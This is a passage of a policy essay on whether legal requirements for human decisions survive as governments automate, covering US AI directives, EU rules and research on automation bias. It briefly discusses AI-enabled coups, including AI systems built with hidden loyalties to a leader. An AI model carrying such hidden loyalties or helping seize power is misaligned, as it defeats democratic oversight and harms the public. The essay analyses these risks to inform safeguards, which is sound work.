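In both replies, a rule restrains the president because people refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the risk that leaders will no longer need those people. A small group, or even one person, could seize power with AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategic planning, cyber offence and weapons development. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen even in an established democracy, and they list heads of state among the most likely to try.

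The summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants. An AI workforce could do the same jobs while being loyal only to the leader. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and that a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Rozenshtein's lecture describes a less dramatic version, in which AI removes the practical limit on how much of the executive branch one president can keep track of. Many American lawyers already hold that the president is entitled to control the entire branch.

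The example of the two officials shows why partial automation can do more damage than the number of jobs automated suggests. If one official is replaced with software that carries out every instruction, the other would lose 10 by refusing and achieve nothing, because the software never refuses. The remaining official therefore complies too, and the agency loses all resistance after automating only half the work.

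The result depends on the assumption that refusals work only in combination. If the law makes a human a gate for each case, in Baum and Laux's sense, one official who refuses can still hold up the cases assigned to them. This favors gates, although an agency can reassign those cases.

A human-decision requirement is unusual because it protects the jobs of people who help enforce it. An agency can weaken it without breaking it by automating work that the rule does not cover. Software might sort the files, draft the legal advice and audit the results, while an official still signs each decision as the statute requires. Most of the colleagues who might have noticed an unlawful instruction, or supported someone who objected to one, would be gone. Replacing lawyers matters too because, unlike a program that writes legal opinions, the officials who resisted the White House over surveillance had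 careers and reputations at stake.

Automation could also make executive abuses less obvious than Madison believed they were. A program's logs may record an unlawful instruction more exactly than any caseworker could describe it, but the executive keeps the logs and could withhold them.

### Relying on elections

Posner and Vermeule conclude that Americans should look to politics for protection. Vermeule (2011), in *The Constitution in 2020*, compares the president to the Tudor monarchs, who in the historian Macaulay's view faced few legal checks but strongly feared provoking the nation. In an interview for Harvard Law School, Vermeule told Stern (2011) that presidents are "slaves to opinion polls" despite their sweeping legal powers.

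Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that discretion brings distrust, so a president who wants the public's confidence has a reason to accept limits voluntarily. Huq explains that the most convincing gestures are those that a badly motivated president would lose too much by making, such as sharing power with opponents or disclosing information. Keeping human officials in charge of sensitive decisions could be one such gesture. A president who has no plans to punish opponents through the benefits system loses little beyond some money and time by leaving caseworkers in place.

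Vermeule argues that a country can safely rely on politics, citing a finding by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 a year, in 1995 dollars, had slid into authoritarianism. Every government in that record needed large numbers of people to carry out its orders, so the finding is weak evidence about a government that does not.

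Elections are also a poor way to protect a procedure that few voters ever see. Voters would have to learn that software was deciding claims, care about it, and put it ahead of everything else they judge a president on. A second-term president does not face them again, so Posner and Vermeule have to rely on the president's concern for a place in history. Huq argues that political pressure restrains presidents only in combination with law. A statute gives opponents a breach to point to, and their opposition makes the breach politically damaging. Even somebody who trusts only elections therefore has a reason to want the requirement in writing, preferably with a duty to publish how many claims an official actually decided.

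### Building the limit into software and contracts

The other conclusion is that if restraint used to come from people who could refuse, engineers should build refusal into whatever replaces those people. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve the people they work for only within the law and refuse illegal instructions. Engineers would not have to translate statutes into code, since current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal language. The law would impose duties directly on the AI agents, somewhat as it does on corporations.

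Davidson and colleagues propose a wider set of measures. AI developers should adopt and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers. Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts, as some have done.

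These proposals answer part of the sceptic's argument. Unlike an official, a program can refuse an unlawful order without risking a pension or having to guess whether colleagues will refuse too. If the same model handles every case, its refusal to follow one instruction stops the policy everywhere.

But the executive can also control the software meant to constrain it. It writes the specification and pays for the system, and it may be able to retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one. Having several suppliers protects the public against one company with hidden aims, but also makes it easier for a president to drop a supplier whose system refuses orders. A contract limit lasts only until the contract ends, and a statute requiring software to follow the law would be another written rule that the executive applies to itself.

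The software's developers must also decide whose reading of the law it should follow. If it follows the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, the president's lawyers can authorise what it would otherwise refuse. If it relies on its own reading, a private company's product can block an elected government, sometimes wrongly. Court rulings are a better guide where they exist, but most new uses of AI will reach an agency before any court has considered them.

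The built-in limit therefore seems most promising where someone outside the executive can test the system and find out if the agency changes it. Congress could, for instance, assign this job to its own auditors and give them access to the model and its logs. Even then, the limit would protect something different from a human-decision requirement, because software that refused every unlawful order could still reject a disability claim that no official had read.

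## The case for keeping the requirement easy to change

Supporters of easily changed rules expect some human-decision requirements to become useless or even harmful, and they want governments to be able to fix these quickly, without first needing the support of 60 senators or a qualified majority of EU governments. They differ in this from people who want the requirements in statute and people who doubt that written rules hold, who both tend to treat the loss of a requirement as a bad thing.

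### Rules written for older AI

The Trump administration took this position in June 2026, when the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. In it, Trump accused previous administrations of slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. He gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and ordered annual reviews of it because AI's capabilities are changing fast. The heads of national security agencies must also review their own AI guidance every year.

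Suppose a statute required an officer to approve every shot that a ship's air defences fire. The officer might manage this against a few missiles but could not keep up if an enemy later attacked with hundreds of drones at once, and sailors might die before Congress amended the law. If the requirement were in a directive instead, the secretary could change it the same day.

The argument is weaker for many civilian decisions, because government software often changes slowly. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that advise judges and parole boards by predicting who will reoffend or miss a court date. Most of these tools use old statistical methods, and one of the most widely used dates from the 1990s. They found only one system in actual use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A statute on these decisions could have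 lasted for decades without new technology making it outdated, though that may change as courts adopt newer AI.

Even for weapons, Congress could set the rule by statute instead of leaving it to an executive directive and still review it often, because it passes a defence policy bill every year and could use that bill to revise the rule.

### Duties that arrive before the standards

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this and the other high-risk duties because harmonised standards, the technical documents that tell a supplier in detail how to meet a legal duty, were late. Some member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess products. The Commission argued that these delays made compliance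 more expensive than expected for businesses and public authorities. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from an industry association that had lobbied for changes to the Act, also complains about missing standards and guidance.

A company selling benefits software has to give the official who reviews its results a way to understand and override them. Without a standard, the company must guess how much explanation is enough and may have to rebuild the product when one is issued.

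The Commission wanted the duties to start some time after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, but no later than a fixed date. Without that date, slow standard-setters could have postponed the duties indefinitely. The Commission was itself responsible for some of the delay, since it was still preparing much of the missing guidance. It estimated that its whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, but it did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The savings figure does not account for harm to people from badly supervised systems during the delay.

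This argument applies to duties about how to build a product. Virginia's rule that a judge must make every pre-trial detention decision needs no technical standard, and a court can follow it from the first day.

### When review adds errors

A human reviewer can correct a program's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An official reviews them all, catches half of the wrong decisions, and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. That corrects 50 errors and adds 45, so review lowers the total from 100 to 95. Now suppose a new version of the program gets only 40 claims wrong. If the official catches and overturns decisions at the same rates, that corrects 20 errors and adds 48, so review raises the total from 40 to 68.

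More generally, let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the official catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the official overturns. Review reduces errors only if *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*). With the invented numbers above, review stops reducing errors once the program's error rate falls below about 9%. A statute passed when the program was worse would still require the official to review every claim.

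There is some evidence that people hold back better software. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, and the median score was 76% for those who could consult a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that may have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

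Other research finds that people miss the mistakes they are there to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had roughly 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from this experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

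Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians who received the normal recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

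Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, are more optimistic about trained people. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed theirs about half as often (6.5% against 11.6%). They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was well tested as when it was untested, while testing made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public.

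The best counter-evidence comes from courts. In the first randomised field trial of a risk tool, with 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but seeing them made no significant difference to the judges' error rates. The tool made more errors than the judges did without it. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts that it did not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who review these studies, see no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. They also describe a simulation in which a more advanced algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7%, with crime measured mainly by missed court dates. Whether the judge should have the last word therefore depends partly on which tool the court uses.

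Whether people over-rely on AI in a study seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. The four that found none had experts doing work that matched their jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. I would therefore not assume that experienced caseworkers behave like online workers paid by the task, although they might if they had only thirty seconds per file.

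Better procedures can also make review more useful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking whether a creditor had met the requirements for winning a case against a debtor who had not responded. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An agency that lets officials approve a decision with one click but makes them write a page to reject it therefore encourages approval. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes written reasons in the highest-stakes cases and random audits to catch officials who approve decisions faster than they could have read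 them.

Critics of human review do not necessarily want to leave decisions to software. Green also argued in 2022 that oversight rules falsely reassure governments that adopt flawed algorithms, and proposed that agencies first show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. An agency that took this advice might have to give up the software and keep its caseworkers.

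### Ways to build in flexibility

A sunset clause, like the one on New York's job protections, forces lawmakers to look at the evidence again before they renew a rule. But it gives up a statute's main advantage, because a president who dislikes human review can veto the renewal. A review clause requires someone to reconsider the rule by a set date, but it is safer because the rule stays in force until someone changes it. The risk is that nobody acts on the review.

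Legislators can also delegate the power to amend parts of a law. The AI Act lets the Commission remove a use of AI from the high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the change does not lower overall protection. Removal also ends the human-oversight duties for that use. The Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting. This power to object resembles the legislative veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, so Congress cannot copy it directly.

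The broadest tool is a power to waive the statute itself. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) uses "big waiver" to mean a power to set aside major requirements enacted by Congress, and sometimes to replace them. Its examples include the No Child Left Behind education law, the Affordable Care Act, and a law that let the secretary of homeland security waive any statute to build a border fence.

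Barron and Rakoff argue that such powers help Congress to legislate. Members who worry about locking in a mistake may accept a detailed rule if they know an agency can adjust it, and parties that disagree can still reach a deal. The statute also gives the agency a much more precise standard than an instruction to provide "effective" oversight would. For example, Congress could require an official to review every refused disability claim, but let the agency use another method if it catches at least as many wrongful refusals.

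Defenders of waiver powers acknowledge that Congress can take credit for a strict rule it expects never to operate, and leave the president to take the blame for waiving it. In *Administrative Forbearance*, Deacon (2016) quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein's warning that waiver is a "particularly dangerous form of government power", partly because officials can use it to reward favourites. Deacon replies that the usual reasons for letting expert agencies make decisions apply equally to letting them lift rules.

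Executive waivers also face a constitutional objection. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items after signing them. Kitchen reads the case as forbidding the executive from acting alone to cancel the legal effect of a statute's text. Barron and Rakoff think big waivers can be constitutional under the ruling.

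### Who may relax the rule

The main objection to keeping a human-decision requirement easy to change is that the body it restrains often has the power to relax it. Under NSPM-11, the heads of the agencies that must follow the guidance also review it each year. They must stay within the president's policy, but nobody outside the executive has to approve a change. The memorandum also gives no one a right to enforce it in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

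An agency has reasons to favour relaxing the rule regardless of the evidence. It saves money immediately by dismissing caseworkers, while claimants are the ones harmed when their claims are wrongly denied. If the requirement exists so that somebody can refuse an unlawful order, the agency's leaders are the least suitable people to decide whether it is still needed, and more accurate software does not settle that question.

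The administration already limits agency heads' discretion over some exceptions. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, such as the policy that no supplier should be able to disable a system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions for no more than a year at a time and must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The same limits would be useful for waivers of human review if the reports went to Congress.

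Supporters of flexibility can reply that Congress could keep the power to relax the requirement by creating a fast-track procedure, as it has done for trade agreements. An agency would propose a relaxation, and both chambers would have to vote on it within a fixed period. Debate would be limited so that 51 senators were enough to pass it. This would satisfy *Chadha* if the president then signed the measure. The procedure would offer little protection when the president's party controls both chambers, but an ordinary statute is not very safe then either.

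A court could approve individual exceptions, as judges issue search warrants. Judges are harder to dismiss than agency staff, but they are not well placed to measure whether review improves thousands of decisions. They might also hear only the agency's side.

An independent agency could do that work better, but only if it is set up. One of Barron and Rakoff's examples was an independent board that could revise payment rules under Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. No president ever appointed a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. Presidents may also try to remove an independent agency's leaders, as Trump did at several agencies in 2025.

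A statute could let the agency tighten human review on its own but require the board's approval to relax it, so that the requirement would stay in force if the board had no members. The board should also be able to run its own tests, because otherwise it would have to rely on figures from the agency that wants the change. For example, it could plant known errors in files and count how many the officials catch.

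## Do executive directives outlast the president who issued them?

Some requirements for human decisions have outlasted the president who issued them, although those set by directive should disappear fastest because an incoming president can end a directive with one signature. Joe Biden's administration put most of its rules on the federal government's own use of AI into directives, and Donald Trump's administration ended the three main ones within 17 months of taking office in January 2025. Civilian agencies must still provide much of the human review that Biden's rules required, but the public rules for national security agencies have largely gone.

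### Three directives and how they ended

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These practices had to include human consideration of adverse decisions. OMB set them in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The order excluded national security systems from that memo, and Biden addressed them separately in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, or NSM-25.

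| Directive | Issued | Ended | Total life | Life under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025, by Executive Order 14148 | 448 days | None |
| M-24-10 | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025, by M-25-21 | 371 days | 73 days |
| NSM-25 | 24 October 2024 | 5 June 2026, by NSPM-11 | 589 days | 501 days |

The total time each directive lasted is a poor guide to durability, because it depends on how late in Biden's term the directive came. Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days because Biden signed it 448 days before leaving office. The last column is more useful, and it shows that the two directives that stemmed from the order outlasted it.

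Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. But the revocation left in place whatever agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). OMB's memo M-24-10 also had some legal support of its own. When a commenter on the draft doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using non-compliant AI, OMB cited two statutes and its general powers over government information technology (*Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024). The memo therefore still applied after the revocation, "at least for now", according to Just Security.

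Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, started a review of the actions taken under Biden's order. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 "as necessary" to fit the new policy of American dominance in AI (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025, *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government's Use of AI*). OMB missed the deadline by ten days.

The wording of that instruction probably mattered. Executive Order 14148 cancelled earlier directives outright, whereas an order to revise a memo where necessary makes the old text the starting point, so OMB's staff need a reason to remove a clause.

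### How long executive orders usually last

Three directives are a small sample, and all three came from a president whose successor belonged to the other party and had campaigned against him. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, covers executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates how likely an order is to end at a given time if it has lasted until then, and can include orders still in force. Thrower found that how long an order lasts depends partly on later politics, including how far the sitting president's views are from those of the president who signed it, and partly on fixed features of the order.

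On that account, Executive Order 14110 was at about as high a risk of being revoked as an order can be. An order that the next president finds useful can last much longer. In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set out principles for trustworthy federal AI and directed agencies to list their AI uses. Biden kept it and built on it, and OMB's 2025 memo still directs agencies to follow it.

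Research of this kind records when an order ends, but a rule can stay in force after the document that contained it has ended. This limitation matters a great deal for human review. A researcher counting memos would record M-24-10 as having ended after 371 days, although some of its clauses are still in force almost word for word.

### What the new memo kept and dropped

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Both memos apply their minimum practices only to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. M-24-10 divided such uses into rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with extra duties for the first group. M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI.

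| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agencies identify the decisions AI may not take without additional human oversight | Agencies ensure oversight "suitable" for the use |
| Human review and appeal | Timely human consideration and possible remedy, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, for all high-impact AI |
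| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | No such duty |
| Refusing AI | A human alternative, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Compliance date | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Waivers | By the agency's chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | The same |

Human review on request survived surprisingly well in M-25-21. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the change as a narrowing from broad human review to an appeals mechanism. That seems too harsh on this clause, since M-25-21 expressly provides "a timely human review" for people affected by AI-enabled decisions and extends it to safety-related uses. Both versions qualify the requirement, one with "where practicable" and the other with "when appropriate". M-24-10 did go further in one respect, because it required agencies that could not offer an appeal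 to create some other form of human oversight.

The loss of notice is more damaging. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision about them, such as the denial of a benefit, and to tell them how to contact the agency. A right to review on request is of little use to someone who does not know that software was involved. Other laws may still entitle the person to a notice, as OMB pointed out in 2024, but that notice might not mention AI.

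M-25-21 also dropped the most concrete part of the oversight clause. M-24-10 required each agency to review its uses of AI and identify which decisions the software could not make without a human, or, in Baum and Laux's terms, where it needed gates. M-25-21 lets agencies judge what oversight is suitable and does not require them to identify such decisions. Where nobody can intervene in time, M-24-10 required a fail-safe, meaning a mechanism that limits the harm if the AI goes wrong. M-25-21 requires one only when it is practicable and consistent with existing agency practices.

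The option to refuse AI has almost disappeared. Under M-24-10, a veteran claiming a benefit could in principle have asked for a human caseworker before AI refused the claim. Agencies did not have to offer this option in fraud, cybersecurity or criminal investigations, and could waive it if it would cause undue hardship. M-25-21 mentions opting out only for pilots, which are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and temporary and the chief AI officer approves them. The memo sets no maximum length for a pilot. *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) lists the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination among the other requirements that were dropped.

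The waiver rules, by contrast, hardly changed. M-24-10 and the new memo both allow a waiver where compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", although Langevin calls the new test more permissive because of this wording. M-24-10 also required agencies to publish waivers, a duty that Brookings presents as new. Under both memos, the chief AI officer must assess the particular system in writing, may not delegate the decision, has 30 days to report it to OMB, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

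During a public consultation under Biden, members of the public complained that OMB's first draft would give chief AI officers too much discretion. OMB then added the annual certification and the published summaries. Both safeguards survived a change of president and party, although no statute required either.

An agency can more easily avoid the rules by deciding that they do not apply to a particular use of AI, in which case it needs no waiver. Both memos list uses that agencies must presume to be covered, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could rebut that presumption, and only after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another "appropriate" official can do so by sending the chief AI officer written documentation.

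### A delay inside the replacement

M-25-21 also gave agencies more time to comply, which the clause-by-clause comparison does not show. Under M-24-10, agencies had to follow the minimum practices from 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI in question, unless they had an extension or a waiver. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* notes that M-25-21 then gave them another year to document the practices and halt any use that did not comply.

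M-24-10's human-review clause was therefore fully binding for 123 of the memo's 371 days. The replacement moved the final compliance date from December 2024 to April 2026, a delay of 488 days. Some agencies presumably continued the reviews they had already set up. But an agency that had ignored the first deadline got the extra time without having to ask for an extension, and its officials could reasonably wonder whether the second deadline would hold.

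This was a delay in the same sense as the EU AI Act's, although it attracted much less attention because it was part of a replacement memo. OMB could make the change without a vote. M-24-10 had capped extensions for agencies at one year, but that cap did not bind OMB.

### What the 2020 statute preserved

OMB could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. Section 104 of the AI in Government Act of 2020, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, requires OMB to issue a memo on AI to every agency and to update it every two years for ten years. Each agency must publish a plan for following the memo, or state that it does not use AI and does not expect to. According to a footnote in M-25-21, the act "required the issuance of this memorandum".

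Congress was much less demanding about the memo's contents. The memo must inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers while protecting civil liberties and security, and identify best practices for dealing with discrimination and unintended consequences. It must also include a template for the agencies' plans. Section 104 does not mention human review, appeals or a right to refuse AI.

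OMB could probably satisfy section 104 by replacing M-25-21 with a five-page memo that recommends faster purchasing, identifies the officials in charge of AI, lists some voluntary methods of testing for bias, and attaches a template. The memo would cover the subjects the statute requires but keep none of the human review, so OMB's rules would then allow an agency to let software refuse benefit claims with no human involved.

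The two-year cycle similarly keeps the guidance from being forgotten but gives every administration a scheduled occasion to rewrite it. To protect human review, Congress could have added one sentence to the list of required contents, such as one requiring that people refused a benefit can have the decision reviewed by an official with the power to reverse it.

The later Advancing American AI Act of 2022 added a requirement, recorded in the U.S. Code, that OMB find a way to make AI contracts follow the section 104 guidance and protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. This helps extend human review to contracts only while the guidance requires such review. The act is more precise about inventories, requiring most agencies to list their uses of AI. That duty continued through the change of president. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56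 agencies submitted entries and that the total more than doubled from 1,757 the year before.

The inventory survived because Congress had required it by statute. The Trump administration chose to keep human review, though its reasons are less certain. It had to issue some memo, which may have helped, since keeping existing clauses is easier than writing new ones. The clauses were also easy to keep because their qualifications let an agency avoid the most burdensome cases. And Trump's 2020 order had already committed agencies to trustworthy AI, so the idea was not only Biden's.

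Agencies can also take years to meet a statutory duty to issue guidance. The first memo was due in September 2021, 270 days after the act passed. OMB published it, as M-24-10, two and a half years late, even though the president in office throughout the delay wanted such rules.

### Whether agencies complied

M-25-21's deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* names six that had met the requirements: the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified some uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department were among the agencies that were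 behind, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The delays matter because these two departments detain and prosecute people. In January, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, was already using an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. ICE classed the app as high-impact but had not finished its impact assessment, FedScoop reported. DHS did not post its updated inventory until July.

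Reclassification is harder to judge. When an agency stops calling a use high-impact, none of the minimum practices apply to it any longer, including human review. Some of these changes were probably corrections, because many federal uses of AI are harmless. But FedScoop also found that the number of high-impact uses disclosed varied widely between agencies, which suggests that they do not all apply the definition the same way.

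Agencies often failed to comply even before 2025. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies and found that nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory. In late 2023, commenters on the draft of M-24-10 asked OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB declined to commit to this in advance, saying it had other ways to oversee agencies. An agency that missed the deadline therefore faced no automatic penalty under either president.

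Officials have also loosened the rules without amending M-25-21. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, advised departments that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind the AI's work and then adopts it, the decision is based mainly on the official's review rather than the AI's output. The minimum practices therefore do not apply.

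Under M-25-21, AI used in pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision, and AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM addressed this point, saying that human oversight alone does not take a tool out of the category. OPM's argument holds if the official starts from the evidence, but a busy manager will often start with the AI's summary of 200 applicants and read only the files it recommends. In the European experiment, hiring and lending professionals followed a biased system's advice as readily as a fair one's, which gives some reason to doubt that review is usually independent.

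Oddly, an official's involvement exempts the tool from the rules on testing, training and appeals that are meant to make that involvement meaningful. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that clearer guidance was generally welcome, but a tool that assesses and recommends candidates could plainly affect who gets the job.

DHS took another route by revising its own AI directive, effective September 2026. The revision keeps most of the 2025 version, including a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. But Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, even a prohibition. Tom Bowman, of the same advocacy group, objected that the officer needs no independent review, does not have to tell Congress or the public,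 and can let a waiver run indefinitely.

A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so if the officer waived human review for a high-impact system, M-25-21's conditions should still apply, including the annual certification and the published summary. M-25-21 doesn't provide this protection where the department's extra prohibitions go further than it does. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the consistency requirement will restrain anyone, because a competent officer could explain away most conflicts.

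Trump formally changed all three of Biden's directives, which he could do easily. Agencies cannot rescind an OMB memo, and in that case a narrower reading of "principal basis" and a wider waiver clause loosened the requirements. Anyone who checked only whether M-25-21 was still in force would have missed both changes.

### The national security rules

NSM-25's companion framework set out what agencies could and could not do with AI in national security systems. It contained some of the most specific human-decision requirements the federal government has published. Agencies could not use AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum. Trained people had to oversee and be responsible for estimates of civilian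 casualties before a strike. The framework also listed high-impact uses that it permitted if agencies followed minimum practices such as human oversight.

Executive Order 14148 had required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind within 45 days. Lee and colleagues expected in April 2025 that Trump would revoke or heavily revise NSM-25, but it survived for another 15 months after the order. Its survival is weak evidence of durability, because Trump could have rescinded it at any time. The administration may have had other priorities.

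On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. EPIC's main complaint was that the new memorandum contains no equivalent to the framework. The new memorandum's public text does not list prohibited uses or mention nuclear weapons, and the phrase "human oversight" appears only once, in an accusation that competitors neglect it.

The White House included a different kind of safeguard in the memorandum. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties and the Constitution. AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor and correct them when needed. Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. These safeguards could all apply to a system that makes its own decisions. A commander can be accountable for a strike that software selected,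 and the ability to correct a system after it has acted is a switch, in Baum and Laux's sense, whereas the nuclear rule had required a gate.

The public text of NSPM-11 may not be the whole policy, because the memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days. That annex could contain restrictions as strict as the old ones or much looser. Some requirements for human decisions also have a separate legal basis. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons remained in force pending its own update, and a December 2024 statute addresses human control over nuclear weapons.

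The memorandum also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due by 3 September 2026. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for such systems, were to keep it as close to M-25-21 as they judged appropriate. If they followed that memo closely, national security agencies would again have a general duty of human oversight and perhaps some form of appeal. M-25-21 would not replace the nuclear rule, because it has no list of decisions that AI may never take. No public version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and NSPM-11 does not require one.

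## Do statutes hold better? The EU, Britain, Brazil and Colorado

Lawmakers have delayed or weakened all four statutory requirements compared here. The EU delayed its rules on human oversight of AI, Britain relaxed a general ban on fully automated decisions, Brazil kept a right to review but dropped the requirement that a human conduct it, and Colorado now requires human review only as far as it is commercially reasonable. None was as easy to undo as Biden's AI order, although Brazil's came close. Lawmakers changed three of the four before they had applied to any decision.

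### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is a list of sensitive uses in the act's Annex III, including many by governments, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits, assessing asylum applications and evaluating evidence for the police. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices.

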